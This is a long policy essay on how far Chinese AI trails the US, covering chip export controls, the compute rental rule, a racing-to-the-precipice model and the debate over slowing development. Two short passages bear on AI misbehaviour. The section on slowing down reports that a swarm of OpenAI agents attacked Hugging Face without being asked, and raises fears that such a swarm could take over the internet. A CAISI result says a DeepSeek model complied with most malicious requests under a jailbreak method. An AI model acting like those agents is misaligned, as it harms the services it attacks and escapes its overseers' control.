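In an April 2025 talk at Carnegie Mellon University, which Sinica Podcast published, Kaiser Kuo asked "how many times do we have to be shocked" by Chinese technology. He said that Americans were only now realising that China makes more than cheap socks and toys. In AI, leads that were supposed to last for years turned out to be much shorter. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says that China was once "up to five years" behind, but gives no date or source for the figure.

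The people who were shocked by K3 had underestimated Chinese AI, since anyone who had followed the trend would have expected a model about that good. Many of them then made the opposite mistake and declared the American lead gone.

A related complaint is that Westerners pay too little attention to what Chinese developers publish. R1 supports this. DeepSeek had released V3, whose training cost became famous, on 26 December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares crashed. According to an observer cited by thezvi, the R1 paper also listed problems that DeepSeek had not had time to fix. The May update fixed them. People who had read DeepSeek's publications more closely would have been less shocked by R1, but the first version would also have seemed less finished to them.

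Some Westerners also expected chip controls or censorship to prevent China from building strong models. The estimate of three years or more dates from about October 2022, when the US introduced its first controls on advanced chips. Chinese developers have since stayed within months of the frontier, so the controls didn't stop them, though they may still have had some effect.

The argument that censorship would hold back Chinese AI has also proved weak. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese regulation probably slowed companies offering AI to the public, but was unlikely to impede work at the frontier. The authorities had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, so the rules had not kept companies out of the market.

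Remler makes a newer version of the case for underestimation, based on influence instead of capability. He warns that developing countries may come to depend on cheap Chinese models and find it hard to switch, so America could keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world. Bloomberg reported his warning in November 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). The headline means "China is overtaking the US in the AI race thanks to cheap models", but ПРАЙМ acknowledges in the article that the United States is still thought to lead at the frontier.

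Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, made a similar argument about customers, telling DW that 98 per cent of them would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a model that is 1 or 2 per cent better. His argument may hold for the cheapest Chinese models, but it doesn't apply to K3, which Digital Trends says costs about as much as Anthropic's mid-range models.

### The case that the West overestimates China

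Qian thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to fear that China is winning, although Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks. She calls these reasons the "but China" bundle. Some are about what goes into AI, such as talent and electricity, and others are about its effects, such as sales and industrial use. With so many arguments, no test result can refute all of them.

Her complaint that people mistake China's plans for achievements fits Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In May 2025 Recorded Future assessed funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and computing power, and found that China was behind or had no clear lead in each. It thought China might outperform the United States at times or in some sectors, but was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

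Qian finds that people generalise about talent from a few examples. Two prominent researchers, Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, returned to China from the United States, but most of their peers stayed. Her criticism is strongest on talent and industry, and weaker at the frontier, where one excellent model is enough to change a country's position.

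She goes too far in the other direction in saying the ECI shows China is "nowhere close to catching up". On the ECI, the lag has not clearly shrunk since early 2025, but whether five or six months counts as close depends on what someone wants to do with the lead. Her explanation that Americans are anxious about losing a race may be right, but their anxiety doesn't show that they have misjudged the size of the gap.

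Recorded Future compares the fear of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had inaccurate information about Soviet missiles until satellite pictures gave them reliable data in 1961. President Lyndon Johnson later admitted, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." The people who panicked over R1 had less excuse than those leaders, because anyone could download the model and test it.

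### Who gains from each story

American AI companies can benefit from claims that their lead over China is large and from claims that it is small. They want investors to believe in a large lead, because a cheap rival threatens their prices and valuations. Investors' views mattered a great deal because, according to DW, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. But a close Chinese rival is useful in Washington. thezvi suspects that many people who say China has caught up really want to prevent AI regulation. A close rival also helps Anthropic argue for tighter chip controls, as long as the American lead still looks worth protecting.

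The belief that China has caught up helps Nvidia argue that export controls have failed and that it should be free to sell more chips there. thezvi calls it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the chips to build even better ones. But the same belief can hurt Nvidia's share price if investors conclude that good models need fewer chips, as happened with R1.

Chinese developers also have shares to sell. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. The South China Morning Post published Chow's article about a lead of weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper and is one of the two companies whose models the article credits with shrinking the lead. The newspaper disclosed the connection, which doesn't prove bias, but readers should take it into account.

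Repeated headlines about record lows also make the gap seem to be vanishing, although they refer to gaps in scores, not time. Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes for investors, reported a record low of 6 per cent for June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of 3 per cent "the lowest on record".

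China Daily is a state newspaper, and Beijing has an interest in looking successful, but success also attracts restrictions. After K3, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

American officials have also described their country's lead as both large and small. Lutnick claimed in 2025 that American AI "dominates", while Sacks used a lead of six to nine months to argue that "every month counts". Accusations of theft help officials reconcile the two views, because they can admit that a Chinese model is good without crediting its developer. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. But she compared training on other models'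 outputs to teaching students to pass tests without really understanding the subject.

People who think the fear of China is exaggerated have a stake in the argument too. 80,000 Hours and thezvi want AI companies to take more precautions, a position that is easier to defend if America has a comfortable lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China.

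An estimate deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of whoever makes it. DeepSeek and Moonshot both had reasons to make stronger claims about their models than they did, and both were more accurate than the journalists who announced that the gap had closed.

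## What the gap implies for export controls

Advocates of looser and tighter American export controls both cite the size of China's lag. According to 80,000 Hours, many people, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, said after DeepSeek-R1 that the controls had failed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for that year, calls them "incredibly successful". The lag alone can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls.

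### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American restrictions began with chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have stopped ASML from selling China the most advanced machines, which no other company makes. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H800 and H20, to stay under the limits. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia processors still reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips.

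In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the controls aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

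Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. His administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang had lobbied Trump personally, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The conditions BIS set in January included a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers and independent testing of the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

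Beijing then kept most of the H200s out to protect its own chipmakers. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

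By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

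### Closing the rental loophole

While US policymakers argued about chip sales, Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. The October 2023 rules banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries such as Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

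In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed it. The administration acted without the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rental restriction exempts computing used for product and social media recommendations.

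The threshold for "significant" is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is low enough that the 300 or so servers Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 would exceed it more than three times over if each held eight H100s, a common arrangement. Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres, because BIS counts them together.

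Chinese developers can still rent computing power overseas for now. On 1 December, BIS issued guidance that gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide each application case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

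It may also depend on the courts. BIS claims that the 2023 rules already banned these rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

### Why the same lag supports opposite conclusions

One argument that the controls failed is that China's lag on the ECI fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four when R1 came out, even though the rules became stricter between 2022 and the end of 2024. On the other side, China has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, so if it is still behind, the shortage of chips is probably an important reason.

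Both sides are comparing the real China with a China that nobody can observe. The formula that converts compute into months gives a rough idea of how different that China might be. This table assumes a measured lag of seven months, effective compute that grows fifteenfold a year, and new algorithms that spread immediately:

| Compute China would have without controls | Months of lag due to the controls | China's position without them |
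|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 0 | 7 months behind |
| 1.6 times as much | 2 | 5 months behind |
| 4 times as much | 6 | 1 month behind |
| 8 times as much | 9 | 2 months ahead |

The 1.6 comes from AI Futures Project's estimate of how much sanctions raise the price of compute in China. The larger factors are hypothetical, but Chinese companies might well have spent more if they could have bought any chip they wanted.

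The last row is probably too favourable to China. Part of China's present position comes from training on American models' outputs, which helps less as a developer approaches the model it is copying. The table also leaves out how the controls help American developers. 80,000 Hours points out that chips are so scarce that when Nvidia can't sell one to China, another buyer takes it, usually an American company.

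Comparisons with other countries don't show how China would do without export controls either. French companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, and France is more than a year behind. Access to chips is clearly not enough, but France is weak evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek would do with more of them.

### What Chinese developers have lost

Chinese executives say the shortage hurts. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These executives have a reason to complain because they want to buy chips, but their statements also contradict Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile. None of the executives estimates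 how many months they have lost.

Delayed releases are more concrete. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that American defences against distillation were partly responsible. Tom's Hardware, which based its story on the Reuters report, blames reduced access to chips. But the rental rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late. The source did expect the rule to push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

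On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a good example of a company working around a shortage.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on, mostly from foreign providers. According to The Business Times, a person who knows its operations said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

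A slower schedule would increase Moonshot's average lag even if its new models were as close to the frontier on release as the old ones, because each would remain its latest model for longer. The average lag is three months longer than the lag on release day if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and six months longer if it releases one every year. Moving from six-monthly to yearly releases would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, but less to China's as a whole, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

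Comparing the lag with the dates of the rules provides little evidence of their effect. The lag averaged about six months in 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 for a quarter of the year, and about seven from January to August 2026, when sales of the better H200 were legal. If changes in sales policy had quick effects, the lag should have shrunk. But hardly any H200s had reached China by August 2026, and a one-month difference is within the error of the index.

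Chinese developers also appear to have got around the controls. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the measured lag reflects badly enforced controls and may be a poor guide to the effect of strict ones.

There is some evidence that enforcement can change where chips go. After Washington threatened to limit shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to re-export AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent. However, Chinese companies could still rent servers that stayed in those countries, so their total compute may have fallen by much less.

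### Why this month's lag is a poor guide

A sales ban leaves a country with the chips it already has. Suppose China's stock would otherwise double every year, and a perfectly enforced ban stops all new supply. After one year China has half the chips it would have had, which adds about three months to its lag by the same formula. After two years it has a quarter, and the added lag reaches about six months. The effect on released models comes later still, because developers need time to train and release them, and at first they can soften it by moving chips from serving customers to training.

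Rules on chipmaking take even longer to affect models. A factory that can't buy a machine may not see its output fall for a year or two, and the lost chips would have gone into data centres later still. Stockpiles add to the delay. The December 2024 rules on memory may not have their full effect until Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

The lag in late 2026 results largely from decisions made between 2023 and 2025, so the models released this winter are a poor basis for judging the November rule. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute even at the end of 2027.

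The rental rule could work faster than a sales ban because a data centre can end a contract, while nobody can take back a chip from a buyer in China. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that losing remote access would mainly affect the large pre-training runs for flagship models. That effect should be visible by mid-2027 for companies in Moonshot's position.

### The case for tighter controls

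Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close largely because the export controls have loopholes, and that the right response to a short lag is to close them. It wants Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese developers renting chips abroad, and to restrict more chipmaking tools and their maintenance. The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps China supports this view, since the chip controls may be working while gains from distillation hide their effect.

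Anthropic's second argument is that timing matters, because a lead would become harder to close as models increasingly help to build their successors. Compute would then bring better algorithms as well as larger models. Anthropic expects AI that could transform the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't match the abilities of that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

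Anthropic answers the objection that controls encourage China to build its own chips by arguing that Beijing was doing this anyway. The Made in China 2025 plan and the national chip fund began years before the 2022 controls. The cloud executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

This is the strongest case for tighter controls, though Anthropic has an interest in them and its figures are rough. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is less than the 16 times that the Institute for Progress estimates under the existing rules, so the two estimates must measure different things.

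### The case that controls strengthen Huawei

Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls. In May 2025, Huang said its share was 50 per cent. He argues that keeping American companies out helps their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 decision with a similar argument in January 2026, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Software makes this argument stronger than sales figures alone would. Developers prefer Nvidia partly because it has spent well over a decade improving its programming tools, CUDA. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is newer and has a reputation for crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their code. Each customer that switches finds faults that Huawei can fix for the next one. If DeepSeek and Z.ai get large training runs to work on Huawei's chips,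 other Chinese developers will find it easier to follow.

Independent analysts accept part of this. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but make China less vulnerable to them later. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, Washington will have less leverage over Beijing.

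There are two good replies. First, Washington allowed H200 sales, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. James reports that domestic chips are already taking over the market. Allowing sales may therefore not win back many customers, although repeated American bans are presumably one reason Beijing doesn't want to depend on Nvidia. Second, memory supply and manufacturing limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. Extra demand can bring it money and better software, but not many more chips in the next year or two. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would remain at least one generation behind in hardware unless the controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time.

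The disagreement is partly about when AI will matter most. If Anthropic is right about 2028, a few extra months of lead could justify export controls even if they make Huawei stronger in the 2030s. If the most important advances come in the mid-2030s, Washington may be giving up influence over China's chip supply just before it needs that influence. A government's view on the timing should affect its policy more than whether the lag is five months or eight.

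### What a wrong estimate would cost

A government can react to either mistake about the gap in more than one way:

| What the government wrongly believes | What it may do | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| China is far behind, so the lead is safe | Sell better chips to China | The lag shrinks sooner than expected, and the chips can't be recalled |
| China is far behind, so the controls must be working | Neglect enforcement | Smuggling and rentals continue, and defenders have less time than they think before dangerous abilities spread |
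| China has caught up, so the controls have failed | Lift the controls | China gets more compute, and the United States loses whatever lead the controls provided |
| China has caught up, so the controls are too weak | Add broad new rules in a hurry | American companies lose sales, allies object, and Chinese developers move to Huawei sooner |

The large public errors since 2025 have mostly made China look closer than it is, so the last two rows deserve the most attention. The reactions to R1 show how easily people can conclude from "China has caught up" that "the controls have failed", without asking what Chinese developers could have built with more chips.

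Letting in all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's count of China's compute, since an H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100. By the same formula, that would shorten the lag by a little under a month. Losing every rented chip in the count would lengthen the lag by about two months, or more if China also missed out on the new chips it had planned to rent. Moonshot's fears suggest that the loss would affect a company that depends on rentals much more.

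These effects are smaller than the disagreements about the lag itself. If someone thinks the lag is four months when it is eight, their error is larger than the estimated effect of either policy. Officials therefore can't tell whether a chip rule worked from changes in the headline gap. They would do better to track how many chips each Chinese developer can use and how long its training runs take.

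### Restricting Chinese models in the United States

In July 2026, after Kimi K3, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Chow lists three difficult questions facing Washington: whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models, how tightly to control access to American models, and how to spread American AI abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

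Unlike chip controls, a ban on Chinese models would not take any compute away from Chinese developers, and it would cost them little revenue from people who download their models for free. It could keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers. Safety is another argument for a ban. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, because criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded or get new ones abroad.

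The gap affects what a ban on Chinese models would cost. If the models were years behind, few Americans would miss them. But they are about half a year behind and their prices are low, so a ban would force many startups to pay more for models that do much the same work.

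## What the gap implies for racing and slowing down

Developers spend weeks or months testing a model before they release it, and could spend longer if no rival were close behind. A company or government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it will be tempted to cut testing short, even if it is wrong about the rival.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this temptation with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

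Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as letting the leader win is worth at least as much. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore:

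$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e} \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

The paper's most surprising result is about information. It compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

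| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

A higher *μ* means that capability matters more, so teams gain less by cutting corners on safety. In every column of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Teams that know they are close realize that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Compared with that, revealing everyone's capability lowers the danger in the table when enmity and *μ* are both low, but raises it in both columns where *μ* is 2.

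### Does the model fit the United States and China?

Some of its assumptions fit well. Precautions do take time. Anthropic, for example, has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Enmity is also high, at least in Washington, where Donald Trump has argued that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited by Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). Anthropic's own argument resembles the formula for the leader's safety. The company expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

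Other assumptions in the model don't match the real AI race well. The real race has no agreed finish line, as Anthropic itself points out. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI system six months behind the frontier can still help someone attack a hospital's computers, so the follower's precautions matter even if it never wins. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

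The real race also has more than two teams. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in capability to each other than to any Chinese developer, so a large lead over China would not stop them from rushing to beat each other. They could use that lead for safety work only if they agreed to slow down together or a law required it.

The paper doesn't cover mistaken beliefs, but its formula suggests how they would affect the risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.5. A leader who knows this chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A leader who thinks the lead is only 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which raises the chance to 70 per cent for no benefit. A leader who thinks the lead is 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.7. A follower who knows the truth can then win by choosing a level just below 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster about 80 per cent. Both errors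 raise the risk, so exaggerating the American lead in the hope of calming the race would be a mistake.

### Two misjudgements from the Cold War

The "missile gap" was an overestimate. In 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the Soviet Union probably had about four in service. The United States still later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

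American intelligence had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. Four months after announcing the test, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

Both errors resemble mistakes that people make about Chinese AI. The missile estimates described what Soviet factories could build, but many people read them as forecasts of what the factories would build. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it was short of good uranium. The Soviets found more uranium, and spies gave them the American design. An analyst who counts only China's chips could make a similar mistake.

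### The dispute over slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set off the current argument in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons to slow down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He thinks "an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want to halt training.

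Amodei also thinks that China limits how much the United States can slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". David Sacks allows even less room for delay, saying that "every month counts". But 80,000 Hours notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with protecting every month of the lead.

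Qian doubts any lead would satisfy the people who want to get ahead first. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none of them gave a clear answer, and their policies implied "the larger, the better". She fears wanting a larger lead will become a permanent argument against regulation.

She is right that a goal without a number can never be met, but Amodei and Anthropic have come close to giving one. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. Under his rule, the United States would need a lead that long to slow down by a year or two on its own.

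ChinaTalk challenged the rule itself in December, arguing that Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so an American slowdown should slow them too. It considers two policies, the first of which restricts what companies use to make progress, such as compute or automated research. The United States would lose part of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. By the compute formula used earlier, a developer that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about three months.

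The other policy lets companies keep building new models but makes them wait longer to release them. If following American models saves China about six months, a six-month wait would slow China by about as long as it delays the American releases. This protects the lead, but it does little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including the export controls he wants to keep.

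The speed limit would be fairly mild. Parekh reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer finishes a new model every six months and the full wait is added to that time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut its pace by a quarter to a third. The real cut would probably be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

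### How long would a seven-month lead last?

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, measured in months of progress at the present pace. If *a* is the new American pace and *c* the new Chinese pace, both as fractions of the present one, China draws level after:

$$T = \frac{7}{c-a} \text{ months}$$

The American frontier is then (1 − *a*) × *T* months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is the extra time for safety work. If the American pace halves, the results are:

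| Chinese pace | Lead gone after | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 months | 7 months |
| 90 per cent | 17.5 months | about 9 months |
| 75 per cent | 28 months | 14 months |
| 60 per cent | 70 months | 35 months |
| 50 per cent | Never | No limit |

Amodei's rule is correct only in the first row, where China doesn't slow down at all. In that case the extra time equals the lead, however much American developers slow down. If the Chinese pace falls to three quarters, the same lead gives twice as much extra time. Gaining one extra year would require the Chinese pace to fall to about 79 per cent, and gaining two would require it to fall to about 65 per cent.

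China's pace is the least certain of these numbers. If the new defences against distillation hold through 2027 and China's lag barely grows, the first row is the safer assumption. We will learn less about it from Anthropic's own delay, because OpenAI can keep advancing the frontier.

A follower can keep advancing for a while after the leader slows down. The best Chinese score on the ECI rose by more than 20 points between July 2023 and May 2024, when the frontier was rising slowly before reasoning models arrived. China was much further behind then and had GPT-4 to aim at, so this may not happen again. If Chinese developers kept their present pace for seven months before dropping to three quarters of it, the lead would last 21 months, rather than the 28 it would last if they slowed immediately.

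Anyone monitoring a slowdown should watch the score gap more closely than the lag. If the American pace halves and the Chinese pace stays the same, the lag remains at seven months for the first seven months, because Chinese models are still passing levels that American models reached before the slowdown. By then the score gap has halved, from about 8 points to 4 on the ECI. If the Chinese pace also falls, to three quarters of its earlier rate, the lag at first grows to a little over nine months while the score gap shrinks by a third.

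### What automated research could change

These calculations assume that both countries would otherwise keep a steady pace. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a speed limit could remove that acceleration without slowing progress below the old pace.

Suppose automated research could double the American pace, but a speed limit keeps it where it was. China, also at the old pace, gets no closer at first. After seven months its models are good enough to automate research too. If its pace then doubles and it has no speed limit, it catches up 14 months after the start. China has fewer chips to run automated researchers, so its pace might rise by only 50%, in which case the American lead would last 21 months.

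Without a speed limit, the American margin would double in the first seven months. This is the strongest version of Sacks's argument, because a month of delay would set American developers back further than it does now. But the case for a speed limit also grows stronger, because the faster AI improves itself, the less time anyone has to notice that something has gone wrong. Nobody has published good evidence on how much automated research would speed up a Chinese developer with far fewer chips, and the size of that speedup could matter more than whether the lead is now five months or nine.

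### Is Beijing racing towards general AI?

Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military thinkers hope AI will help China overtake the United States. Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 fits that view. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI.

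By contrast, Kyle Chan testified that the state mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 supports him, since its headline targets are for adoption, such as the use of AI agents and devices. Beijing's decision to keep out most of Nvidia's H200 chips is even better evidence, because a government that expected general AI within two years and wanted to build it first would probably have let them in.

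The evidence favours Chan for now, though outsiders can't see what China's leaders discuss in private. The leaders may still intend to win the race but accept a delay to gain independence from American chips. Their aims could also change, particularly if they came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Chinese companies don't need the state's encouragement to compete. Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek's goal is general AI. In the calculations above, the Chinese pace therefore depends more on what companies can do with their chips than on what Beijing wants. Beijing's aims matter more to how it would respond to an American slowdown, whether with a crash programme or with talks.

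### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold such talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical except that it uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both versions provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentions slowing down.

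Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that, for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

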